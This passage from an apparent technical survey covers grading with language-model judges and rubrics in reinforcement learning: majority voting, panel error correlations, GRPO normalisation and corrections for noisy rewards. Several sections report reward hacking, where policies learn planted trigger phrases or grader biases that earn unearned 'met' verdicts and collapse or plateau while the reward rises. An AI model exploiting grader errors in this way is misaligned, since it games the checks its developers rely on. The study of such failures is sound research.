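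The findings are consistent with each other if grader size matters more the more a criterion leaves for the grader to work out. Checking "states that the answer is 144" takes little reasoning, while checking "uses a valid method" or judging an image or a long coding trajectory takes much more. Most of the text experiments used rubrics that already supplied much of what the grader would otherwise have to work out. The rubric writer for RaR-Science had reference answers, QUBRIC puts the required content into its criteria, and EvoLM's rubric writer learned to do the same.

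A small grader probably also needs a sensible threshold for "met". In its written verdicts, the 1.7B model marked nine in ten unmet criteria as met, so a policy would learn little from them, but a few hundred labelled responses were enough to train a usable probe on the same model. The rewards probably also have to keep separating the responses that the policy currently writes. This may become harder late in training, when most responses in a group meet the obvious criteria and differ only in finer points. A larger grader could be more useful then, although the 8B probe shows that size alone doesn't guarantee it.

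A direct test would use two versions of each rubric, one that includes the expected content in its criteria and one that doesn't. Graders of several sizes would train policies on both versions, with the rubrics fixed and several random seeds for each combination. Experts, or a model that had supplied no labels to any grader, would score the trained policies. If the explanation is right, larger graders should train clearly better policies when the rubrics lack the expected content, and that advantage should mostly disappear when the rubrics include it.

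Developers can monitor a small grader during training with few extra verdicts. Every few hundred steps, they could have a stronger grader score a few groups of the policy's current responses and check whether the two graders rank the responses in each group similarly. Eight groups in a run like Xie and colleagues' would take about 240 verdicts, or roughly 0.1% of the total. That would have been enough to show that the 8B probe was giving every response almost the same reward.

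## Repeated grading and panels of graders

A small grader costs so little that a developer could run it several times on every criterion and take the majority verdict. A developer can also take the majority verdict of a panel of different graders. Both methods reduce errors that vary from vote to vote, but neither removes an error that all the votes share.

Let p be the chance that one run of a grader gives the right verdict on a particular criterion. If the runs are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance that the majority is right:

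| Chance that one run is right | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

A majority vote over repeated gradings favors the verdict the grader gives most often, whether or not it is right. Two graders with the same accuracy can therefore benefit very differently from voting. If a grader has an 80% chance of being right each time it grades a criterion, taking the majority of nine votes raises its accuracy to 98%. If it is always right on four-fifths of the criteria and always wrong on the rest, voting leaves its accuracy at 80%.

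### How many votes are five votes worth?

The correlation r between votes measures how often they are wrong on the same items. It is 0 for the first of these graders and 1 for the second. When n votes each have variance s², the variance of their average is

variance of the average = (s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1) r)

Independent votes would have a variance of s² / n, so the correlated ones carry as much information as a smaller number of independent votes:

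effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Five votes are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes if r is 0.70, and only 1.05 if r is 0.94. Adding more votes hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.4 in the first case and 1.06 in the second.

These values of r are realistic for repeated runs of one model. In a July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues sampled the same grader several times on LLMBar and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Qwen3 1.7B was right on 46.3% of the 419 items with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of eight items. Across the repeated-vote panels, predictions of panel accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent votes and 0.8 when they included the correlation.

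LLMBar's items are pairwise comparisons, but figures from other studies allow a rough estimate of r, the correlation between runs' errors, for single criteria. GPT-5 mini's repeated verdicts on ProfBench differed on 2.8% of criteria, and its kappa against the experts implies that about 20% of its verdicts were wrong. Two runs with independent errors would differ on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of criteria, so r is about 1 − 2.8 / 32, or 0.91. Five votes would then be worth 1.08 independent votes. Some of this correlation may come from the labels, since a wrong gold label makes every run look wrong.

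### Majority voting on RuVerBench

Peng and colleagues tested voting directly on single criteria. They ran six graders nine times each on a fifth of RuVerBench, with a sampling setting that lets answers vary. The table shows the average change in balanced accuracy, in points, compared with one such run, and the range across graders.

| Votes | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
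| 3 | +0.4 (−0.2 to +0.9) | +1.6 (+0.4 to +3.3) |
| 5 | +0.6 (−0.1 to +1.1) | +1.9 (−0.1 to +4.3) |
| 7 | +0.6 (+0.1 to +1.2) | +1.8 (−1.3 to +4.5) |
| 9 | +0.7 (+0.3 to +0.9) | +1.6 (−3.6 to +4.0) |

Most of the gain from repeated grading comes from the first three votes, and votes after the fifth add very little. Peng and colleagues recommend starting with three to five. Repeated grading helps more on coding tasks, probably because a grader that searches a long trajectory finds different evidence each time. The gain also depends on the grader. On coding, five votes added 4.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash but only 0.3 for Seed 2.0 Pro, whose scores varied the least between runs.

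The decline at nine votes comes mainly from gpt-oss-120b, which gained 0.6 points with three votes and lost 3.6 with nine. On the one-fifth of coding criteria where it was usually wrong, a single run was right 10.5% of the time, a majority vote of three runs 6.5%, and a majority vote of seven 2.4%. With nine votes, the figure is zero by definition, because the same nine runs determined which criteria belonged to this group. The size of the overall loss is uncertain, since two verdicts on unmet criteria could account for it. But the pattern matches the table of probabilities, where voting makes a grader more consistently wrong whenever p is below one half.

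### Panels of different graders

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether graders from different companies make different mistakes, using nine models from seven families. The models labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each gold label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the correlation between graders' mistakes in a panel of 21 that checks e-commerce labels. The table compares both panels with two that Hossain and colleagues tested on pairs of responses.

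| Panel | Graders | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between graders of the same family and 0.34 between graders of different families, so adding a grader from another family helps more than adding another prompt. The *SynthAVE* panel was more accurate than each of its members. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the items, about the same as its best member (71.8%). On a second dataset, it was clearly worse than its best member (77.7% against 84.2%). Voting methods that give better graders more weight barely helped.

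The number of effective votes doesn't predict accuracy, as Hossain and colleagues stress. In their comparison on 400 pairs, a panel of five small open models had 2.8 effective votes, and its majority vote was 70.5% accurate. The three frontier models had only 1.4 effective votes but were 93.3% accurate. Adding the small models and three Gemini models to the frontier panel raised its effective votes to 3.8 but lowered its accuracy to 91.5%. A weak grader can be independent simply because it makes many mistakes that the other graders don't.

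Label errors may also inflate these correlations, especially for accurate graders. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and each grader misjudges a random 3% of pairs. Each grader would appear 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.59, even though their real errors were independent. That is close to what Hossain and colleagues found for the frontier models. They checked the effect of label noise on the small models, whose own errors far outnumber any label errors. Reversing up to 10% of the labels raised the correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23.

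RuVerBench, whose labels were checked more carefully, provides a rough estimate for single criteria. If its three leading graders each err on 5% to 12% of criteria, the overlap of 16% to 21% between their errors would imply a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3, making the three worth about two independent votes. With an error rate of 7% each on research reports, their majority would be wrong on 2% to 6% of criteria, depending on how often all three err together. Peng and colleagues could calculate the actual figure from the verdicts they already have.

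Panels look less promising for criteria with graded levels. In all seven sets that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, graders agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Each company's more expensive model also tended to repeat the confident errors of the decision models, so a panel of stronger models might not correct them. A majority vote also can't recover standards that the human raters used but the rubric didn't state.

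A model can also replace one person on a panel of human graders. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, tested this on 631 German student answers in economics and medicine, each rated by two to five people. On 91 of 103 criteria, agreement within the panel stayed the same or rose when the best combination of model and prompt replaced one person. On most tasks, they picked the best from about 50 combinations, so it may do less well on new answers.

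### What disagreement reveals

Disagreement among graders can help locate errors even when voting corrects few of them. In Pan and colleagues' tests for RubricEval, graders matched human labels far more often when all four agreed than when they split. Unanimity is still weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine graders gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and that label was wrong for 9% of the 319. If the graders had been just as accurate individually but made their errors independently, they would almost never have all agreed on a wrong label.

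In an evaluation, a person can judge the criteria that graders disagree on. Hossain and colleagues also tried ranking items by how independent the agreeing graders were, so that agreement between graders that make similar errors counted for less. This helped when they deliberately introduced certain kinds of shared error, but on eight factuality datasets their selection procedure chose ordinary majority voting every time.

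### Five graders, one rubric

In training, the choice of grader can matter even when the rubric stays the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with five different graders. Each grader read the whole rubric, without weights, and returned a single rating, so the experiment doesn't test verdicts on separate criteria, although the final HealthBench evaluation uses them. GPT-4o mini graded answers to 3,931 English prompts in that evaluation, and GLM-5.3-Flash later regraded some of the trained models' answers.

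| Grader in training | HealthBench score | 95% interval | Regraded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 | 0.246–0.267 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.286–0.307 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.299–0.320 | 0.290 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | 0.312–0.332 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.328–0.349 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 | 0.329–0.349 | 0.308 |

The policies trained with the best and worst graders scored 0.043 apart, slightly more than the 0.039 gap between the worst policy and the untrained model. GPT-4o mini's apparent tie for first place seems to be partly due to its use as the grader in both training and evaluation. When GLM graded the same answers, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini scored 0.031 lower, while the one trained with DeepSeek scored 0.007 lower.

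No grader produced the best policy on every task. Training with DeepSeek as the grader produced one of the two best medical policies but the worst science policy, which scored 34.5% on half of GPQA-Diamond, compared with 40.6% for the best policy trained with a single grader. Response length also affects the medical ranking. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b wrote such long answers that its score fell to 0.208, below the untrained model, on a 1,000-prompt subset where answers were cut off at 1,024 tokens.

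### Averaging, soft scores and dropped responses

Liu and colleagues then combined two graders in three ways:

- **Averaging** takes the mean of the two ratings.
- **Soft scores** use the probabilities that a grader assigns to the ratings 1 to 5. Each grader's expected rating counts in proportion to 1 / (1 + variance), so a confident grader has more influence. Suppose one grader puts 90% on a rating of 4 and 10% on 5, while the other is split evenly between 2 and 4. Their expected ratings are 4.1 and 3.0, and the combined rating is 3.71 rather than the plain average of 3.55.
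- **Dropping disagreements** removes the influence of a response when the ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, usually 30%, or 1.2 points on a five-point scale. The method replaces its reward with the average of the remaining responses in the group. Its advantage in GRPO is then zero.

| Graders and method | HealthBench score | 95% interval | Regraded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
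| Gemini and DeepSeek, average | 0.307 | 0.297–0.317 | – |
| The same, with dropping | 0.347 | 0.337–0.357 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, soft scores | 0.330 | 0.320–0.339 | – |
| The same, with dropping | 0.364 | 0.353–0.374 | 0.355 |

Averaging gave a result between those of the two graders alone. Only the combination of soft scores and dropping clearly beat the best single grader under both evaluators. The other version with dropping did worse than DeepSeek alone when GLM graded the answers. On GPQA-Diamond, where Liu and colleagues averaged five training runs, the best combination scored 41.2%, but its lead over the best single grader wasn't statistically significant.

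The HealthBench intervals reflect the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs, which may be large. On the 1,000-prompt subset, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% of responses dropped and 0.330 with 5% dropped. Dropping 2% is unlikely to do so much harm if dropping 5% helps, so chance differences between runs, or answers that exceeded the length limit, are more plausible explanations. Liu and colleagues chose the 30% threshold for their best combination on one half of the HealthBench prompts and confirmed its score on the other half. This shows that the policy does well on new prompts, but not that another training run would produce an equally good policy.

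Liu and colleagues consider dropping to be the most important part of the method, but the evidence is mixed. With ordinary whole-number ratings, the policy trained using both DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini with dropping scored only 0.295, well below the policies trained using either grader alone. In another test, GPT-4o mini supplied all the rewards and DeepSeek only identified disagreements. That policy scored 0.342, compared with 0.339 without dropping.

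In four further runs with GPT-4o mini and a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the responses dropped over disagreements. For one question, an essential criterion required the response to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The response argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o mini rated the response 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Dropping the response removes GPT-4o mini's mistaken reward, but also DeepSeek's correct penalty.

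A filter that first subtracted each grader's usual generosity would find more of the unusual disagreements. Separate verdicts on each criterion would also show which requirement the graders disagreed about, so a third grader could check only that one. Neither change would help with errors that both graders make, since these cause no disagreement. How such errors correlate within a group of responses matters especially for GRPO.

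### More votes or a better grader?

Taking the majority of three votes triples the number of calls, but a developer can often skip the third call because it can't change the majority when the first two agree. A grader whose runs differ on 3% of criteria would need an average of only about 2.03 calls per criterion to produce the same verdicts as three votes.

Asking a grader to write out its reasons is usually worth trying before voting, at least for graders that don't reason by default. Written reasons helped such graders much more on RubricEval than voting helped on RuVerBench, although the benchmarks differ.

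Whether voting helps more than switching to a better grader depends on the model. On RuVerBench's coding criteria, five votes raised Kimi K2.6's score by 3.0 points, but GPT-5.4 scored 5.1 points higher than Kimi. Five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 4.3 points, more than the 2.5-point gap between it and the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. These comparisons are approximate because the voting gains were measured on a small subset. They suggest that voting can compete with using a larger model when a grader's verdicts vary a lot between runs.

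A more expensive grader isn't always better. In tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost as much as 11 runs of GPT-5.6 Luna but was more accurate on only one of the two yes-or-no sets. Liu and colleagues compared graders used in training. Grading with GPT-4o cost $18.42 and produced a policy that scored 0.335, while GPT-4o mini cost $0.99 and produced one that scored 0.339. Their best two-grader combination, which paired GPT-4o mini with a second grader, raised the score to 0.364 and the grading cost to $4.46.

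Some training runs may not need a verdict on every criterion. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) estimate how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from poor ones. The grader then judges only the criteria that should be most informative about the current responses. With half of the criteria judged, the trained policy's average score was within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all of them judged. With every criterion judged, the same statistical model gained 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO, so halving the verdicts lost roughly that gain. Each result comes from one training run, but they suggest comparing extra votes with other uses of the same grading budget, such as grading more responses once.

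## Random and systematic grader errors in reinforcement learning

Voting and panels leave some grader errors uncorrected, and the policy then trains on them. Random errors mostly slow learning, but if the grader errs more often on responses written in a particular way, the policy can learn to write that way instead of meeting the criterion.

### How random errors weaken the reward

Take a single criterion and let v be the true verdict, 1 for met and 0 for unmet. The grader has a false positive rate of a and a false negative rate of b. When the criterion is met, the grader answers "met" with probability 1 − b, and when it is unmet, with probability a. One formula covers both cases:

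expected verdict = a + (1 − a − b) × v

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a response that meets the criterion earns 0.8 on average, and one that doesn't earns 0.1. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. This gap equals 1 − a − b, which is Youden's J, and J also determines how much a grader shrinks the gap between two models on a benchmark. If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information. If a + b exceeds 1, J is negative, and training makes the policy more likely to fail the criterion.

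Every response receives the same constant a, so it favours none of them. On average, the policy moves in the same direction as it would with a perfect grader, but only 0.7 times as far. More steps or a higher learning rate can make up for this, but not always fully. Many training runs include a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Grader errors shrink the reward but not the penalty, so the policy may stop improving at a lower level of performance rather than just improve more slowly.

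### What GRPO's normalisation changes

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes a. Many versions then divide by the group's standard deviation. If errors only shrank the rewards, this division would restore them to full size. But random errors also scatter the rewards, which raises the standard deviation. Suppose a share p of a large group truly meets the criterion, so that the grader accepts a share q = a + (1 − a − b)p. Compared with a perfect grader, the normalised signal is then smaller by the factor

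(1 − a − b) × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

| Share of responses that truly meet the criterion | Factor without division | Factor with division |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Dividing by the standard deviation therefore doesn't repair the loss, and makes it worse when nearly all or very few responses meet the criterion.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also magnify random grader errors. If all eight responses in a group fail the criterion, the policy should learn nothing from them. But with a = 0.1, there is a 57% chance that the grader accepts at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that response has an advantage of +0.875 before the division and about +2.6 after it. Random false positives are equally likely to fall on any of the eight responses, so these updates cancel out over many groups, but each one still pushes the policy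 in an arbitrary direction.

### Rubrics with several criteria

A rubric's reward is a weighted sum of verdicts, so the formula applies to each criterion separately. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, true verdict vⱼ and error rates aⱼ and bⱼ, and W is the sum of the positive weights, then

expected reward = constant + Σ wⱼ(1 − aⱼ − bⱼ)vⱼ / W

If the factor is the same for every criterion, the errors shrink the whole reward evenly. If it varies, they change the rubric's relative weights, because the policy trains as if criterion j had weight wⱼ(1 − aⱼ − bⱼ). The peanut rubric with invented error rates shows the effect.

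| Criterion | Weight | 1 − a − b | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call emergency services | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Use an injector | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Give an antihistamine tablet | −4 | 0.3 | −1.2 |

One response only tells the user to call emergency services, which scores 5 points. Another gives all three pieces of advice and scores 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 points. With the effective weights, the first scores 4.5 and the second 4.8, so on average the grader gives the worse response a higher score. Random errors can therefore teach a policy to prefer worse responses if the grader is much less accurate on some criteria than on others.

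Using more criteria also helps because independent errors on 25 criteria partly cancel within one response. The total score then has less scatter, so dividing by the standard deviation restores more of the lost signal.

### Errors that depend on the response

So far, an error has depended only on whether the criterion was met. Now suppose the grader tends to accept "tells the user to use an injector" when a response merely contains a paragraph about injectors. It accepts 90% of responses with such a paragraph, whether or not they give the advice, and keeps its usual error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on the others. The policy writes two responses:

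| Response | True verdict | Right advantage | Expected verdict | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the advice, no background paragraph | Met | +0.5 | 0.8 | −0.05 |
| Background paragraph, no advice | Unmet | −0.5 | 0.9 | +0.05 |

On average, training now makes the second response more likely. Later groups therefore contain more background paragraphs, and each undeserved "met" reinforces the policy's tendency to write them.

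If the paragraph raised the false positive rate only to 0.3, the response with the advice would still win this comparison. But in a group where no response gives the advice, those with the paragraph would earn 0.3 on average and the others 0.1, so the ranking would depend on the paragraph. Such groups are common early in training, when the policy fails most of the harder criteria.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, express the same idea as a covariance between the grader's verdict and the direction in which a response moves the policy, taken among responses with the same true verdict. This covariance is zero when errors are random, but when they are systematic it shifts the update, and making the rest of the reward more accurate doesn't remove that shift.

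### Injecting errors and correcting for them

Cai and colleagues tested random grader errors on maths problems, where the reward is a single verdict on whether the final answer is correct. They trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and reversed some of the verdicts, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2.

They also tried two corrections. The backward correction replaces each verdict with an estimate of the true one:

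corrected verdict = (verdict − a) / (1 − a − b)

An acceptance becomes 1.29 and a rejection −0.14, which average to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The forward correction multiplies the update for an accepted answer by b and the update for a rejected one by b − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. These multipliers average 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so the gap between correct and wrong answers is still 0.7, but the correction works without knowing a. It also avoids dividing by 1 − a − b, which magnifies random variation when the grader is weak.

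Both corrections beat uncorrected training on the average of six maths tests and came close to training with correct rewards. When Cai and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong error rates, the forward correction was hardly affected, but the backward one did worse if the rates were too high.

They also measured how training affected general knowledge and reasoning. These are the scores of Llama 3.2 3B on four tests outside the training task:

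| Training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 73.9 | 55.0 | 28.4 |
| Correct rewards | 61.1 | 73.9 | 55.9 | 29.1 |
| Noisy rewards | 50.0 | 43.9 | 33.9 | 19.4 |
| Noisy rewards, backward correction | 60.8 | 73.8 | 55.6 | 28.8 |
| Noisy rewards, forward correction | 61.3 | 74.2 | 56.1 | 29.2 |

A factor of 0.7 should slow learning but not lower the ARC-Challenge score by 30 points. The 19.4% on GPQA is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may have partly lost the ability to answer in the required form. The average update still points in the right direction, so a plausible cause is that the scatter in individual updates gradually damaged the model.

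It is unclear why the corrections help so much. With yes-or-no rewards, the backward correction only rescales the verdicts and adds a constant, and GRPO's normalisation would cancel both changes. Cai and colleagues point this out and therefore use a fixed or slowly changing scale instead of the group's standard deviation. But the uncorrected run seems to use ordinary GRPO, so the runs differ in normalisation as well as correction. A noisy run with the same scale and no correction would show whether the normalisation or the correction is responsible.

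For a rubric, the backward correction would divide each verdict by its own factor. In the peanut example, this would restore the weights of 5, 3 and −4, and GRPO's normalisation wouldn't cancel the change because it does more than rescale the reward. But the correction would also make errors on the tablet criterion count more than three times as much, because that criterion's factor is only 0.3.

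Cai and colleagues then studied the natural errors of a rule-based checker, which rejects some correct answers because of their format. They estimated b by having a small language model recheck a random 10% of the rejected answers. The table gives the average score on the six tests.

| Policy | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Checker with rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction | Language-model grader |
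|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 | 29.6 |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. The last column is more relevant to rubrics, which also rely on language-model graders. Training with such a grader produced a worse policy than training with the rule-based checker every time, and it left Llama below its untrained score. In a separate check of 500 answers, a language-model grader wrongly accepted 168 and wrongly rejected 81, while the rule-based checker wrongly accepted none and wrongly rejected 52.

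In a last test, the false negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Both corrections still helped, raising the average score from 17.6 to more than 31. However, a policy can learn to avoid the formats rejected more often without making its answers worse, so the test doesn't show how well the corrections work against false positives that a policy can learn to cause.

### Errors shared within a group

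Even random errors may not be independent across responses. Answers to the same question often take the same form, so a checker that misreads one may misread them all. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this on 24,998 groups of eight maths answers by Qwen2.5 1.5B. The correlation between errors within a group was 0.53, so by the formula used for repeated votes, eight answers provide about as much evidence about errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

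Correlated errors change which questions the policy learns from. Suppose four of the eight answers to a question are correct, but the checker can't read the form those four are in. All eight receive 0, and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the same number of errors were spread over many groups, each group would still provide a weaker but usable signal. Shared errors can therefore permanently prevent a policy from learning from some questions, and sampling more answers to those questions doesn't help.

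The correlation of 0.53 is less certain than its narrow confidence interval (0.50 to 0.56) suggests. Xin notes that it may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. The calculation also uses only the checkers' verdicts and the official answers, not the human labels collected for another part of the study, and Xin doesn't explain how it distinguishes a checker's error from a wrong answer. Wrong answers also cluster by question, so confusing the two would inflate the correlation. Xin didn't train a policy.

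Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for rubrics. It could be high when the criterion causes the errors, for example through a vague phrase that the grader interprets generously for all eight responses. This generosity cancels within the group, but errors caused by wording that differs between the responses do not, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

### What 58 studies found

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, published up to September 2026. It concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often errors occur. Random errors mostly delay learning. False positives that a policy can learn to trigger lead to collapse or to a plateau, where real performance stalls while the grader's reward keeps rising.

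Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. In an experiment by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5 7B reached 72.0% on a maths test with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the simple formula doesn't predict. False positives also do more harm than false negatives. In work by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) on programming tasks with a factor of 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

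Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared errors that affect whole groups of responses with errors that affect single responses. Reversing the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This fits the idea that errors shared by a whole group distort learning less than scattered ones, although reversing a group's rewards isn't the same as giving all its members the same score.

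Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on exploitable errors. They planted false positives in arithmetic tasks by having the checker accept wrong answers that contained a certain word or phrase. One trigger reduced the share of solved problems from 85.6% to 0.6%, and another made it stall at 64.3%. A third worked only half the time, and the policy never came to rely on it. The damage depended on the advantage a trigger gave multiplied by how often the untrained policy already produced it. A rare trigger with a large advantage can therefore be less dangerous than a common one with a moderate advantage.

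With a fully reliable checker used once every ten steps, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. Preventing a collapse required using the checker every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

Only some false positives are exploitable. According to Gupta and Joshi, incomplete software tests raised one policy's training reward by 8.4 points without hurting its performance on new problems. Their review also covers an experiment with rubric rewards in which researchers planted eight biases in a grader. The policy exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never discovered the other two.

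The evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several central results come from a single training run. Qwen may also be a misleading choice for studying noise. Qwen2.5-Math 7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, so it had probably seen many of these problems before. Some of its apparent tolerance of grader errors may come from what it already knew.

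Each answer in mathematics also gets one verdict, usually by comparison with a known solution. A rubric spreads the reward over many criteria, so a model gains less reward by exploiting any one of them but has more of them to exploit.

### Separating grader errors from gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the problem directly with rubric rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the grader. Their reference panel of three frontier models was not used in training.

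To find grader errors, the researchers have the training grader and the panel apply the same rubric to the same responses. To find gaps in the rubric, they have the panel compare the trained and untrained policies with and without the rubric. If the panel prefers the trained policy only when it uses the rubric, the rubric has missed something that the panel considers important.

The first test uses the criteria that the training grader has newly accepted since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues calculate the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. The table compares this share with the graders' accuracy before training. False positives and false negatives are percentages of all verdicts.

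| | GPT-4o mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| False positives and false negatives, medicine | 10.3% and 6.8% | 4.8% and 3.2% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| False positives and false negatives, science | 19.8% and 4.4% | 5.5% and 2.4% |
| New acceptances that the panel rejects, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
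| New acceptances that the panel rejects, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The random-error model can't explain GPT-4o mini's results. If the untrained policy met about 30% of the criteria, as the panel's scores suggest, the factor 1 − a − b was about 0.6 for GPT-4o mini and a little over 0.8 for gpt-oss-120b. Random errors at those rates would have given GPT-4o mini roughly 70% to 75% of gpt-oss-120b's signal. Instead, the panel's score for the medical policy trained with GPT-4o mini rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, stalled, and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the reward from GPT-4o mini kept rising.

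HealthBench scores assigned by GPT-4.1 confirm this pattern. The policy trained with GPT-4o mini as the grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The one trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Training with the weaker grader therefore led to a plateau and a slight decline, but the policy remained better than before training.

The rise from 39% to 65% may exaggerate how much the grader deteriorated. When a policy stops improving, it adds few real successes, so mistakes and chance changes make up more of the new acceptances even if the grader's error rate stays the same. But gpt-oss-120b's policy also levelled off on HealthBench late in training without a similar rise. The growing gap between GPT-4o mini's reward and the panel's score is stronger evidence that the grader deteriorated. The shares are probably too low, because they count only errors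 where all three panel members rejected the criterion and leave out those where the panel split.

Larger policies had the same problem. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of acceptances that were rejected again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although these policies earned higher scores from the panel.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 and a smaller model to sort 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria by cause. In 36% the response met only part of the criterion, in 35% the grader credited something the response only implied or left out, and in 29% the grader accepted a related but different point. These proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both graders, though GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many such errors as the other. The policies therefore seem to have written more of the incomplete or imprecise statements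 that the grader already tended to accept, rather than discovered an unusual trick.

### Knowing when to stop

Calling three frontier models at every stage is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. The policy generates ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in its context. The researchers then measure the likelihood the policy assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods move closer together as the policy learns what the rubric requires.

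This gap followed the panel's score closely in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. It stopped closing at about the time real progress stopped, which GPT-4o mini's reward did not show. In the medical runs with GPT-4o mini, stopping at the gap's turning point would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score across the three policy sizes. Choosing the stage with the highest training reward would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The difference is small because the decline was small, but the method could help more in a run that collapses.

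### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

Better grading didn't solve the second problem. When the panel judged with the rubric, it preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
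|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

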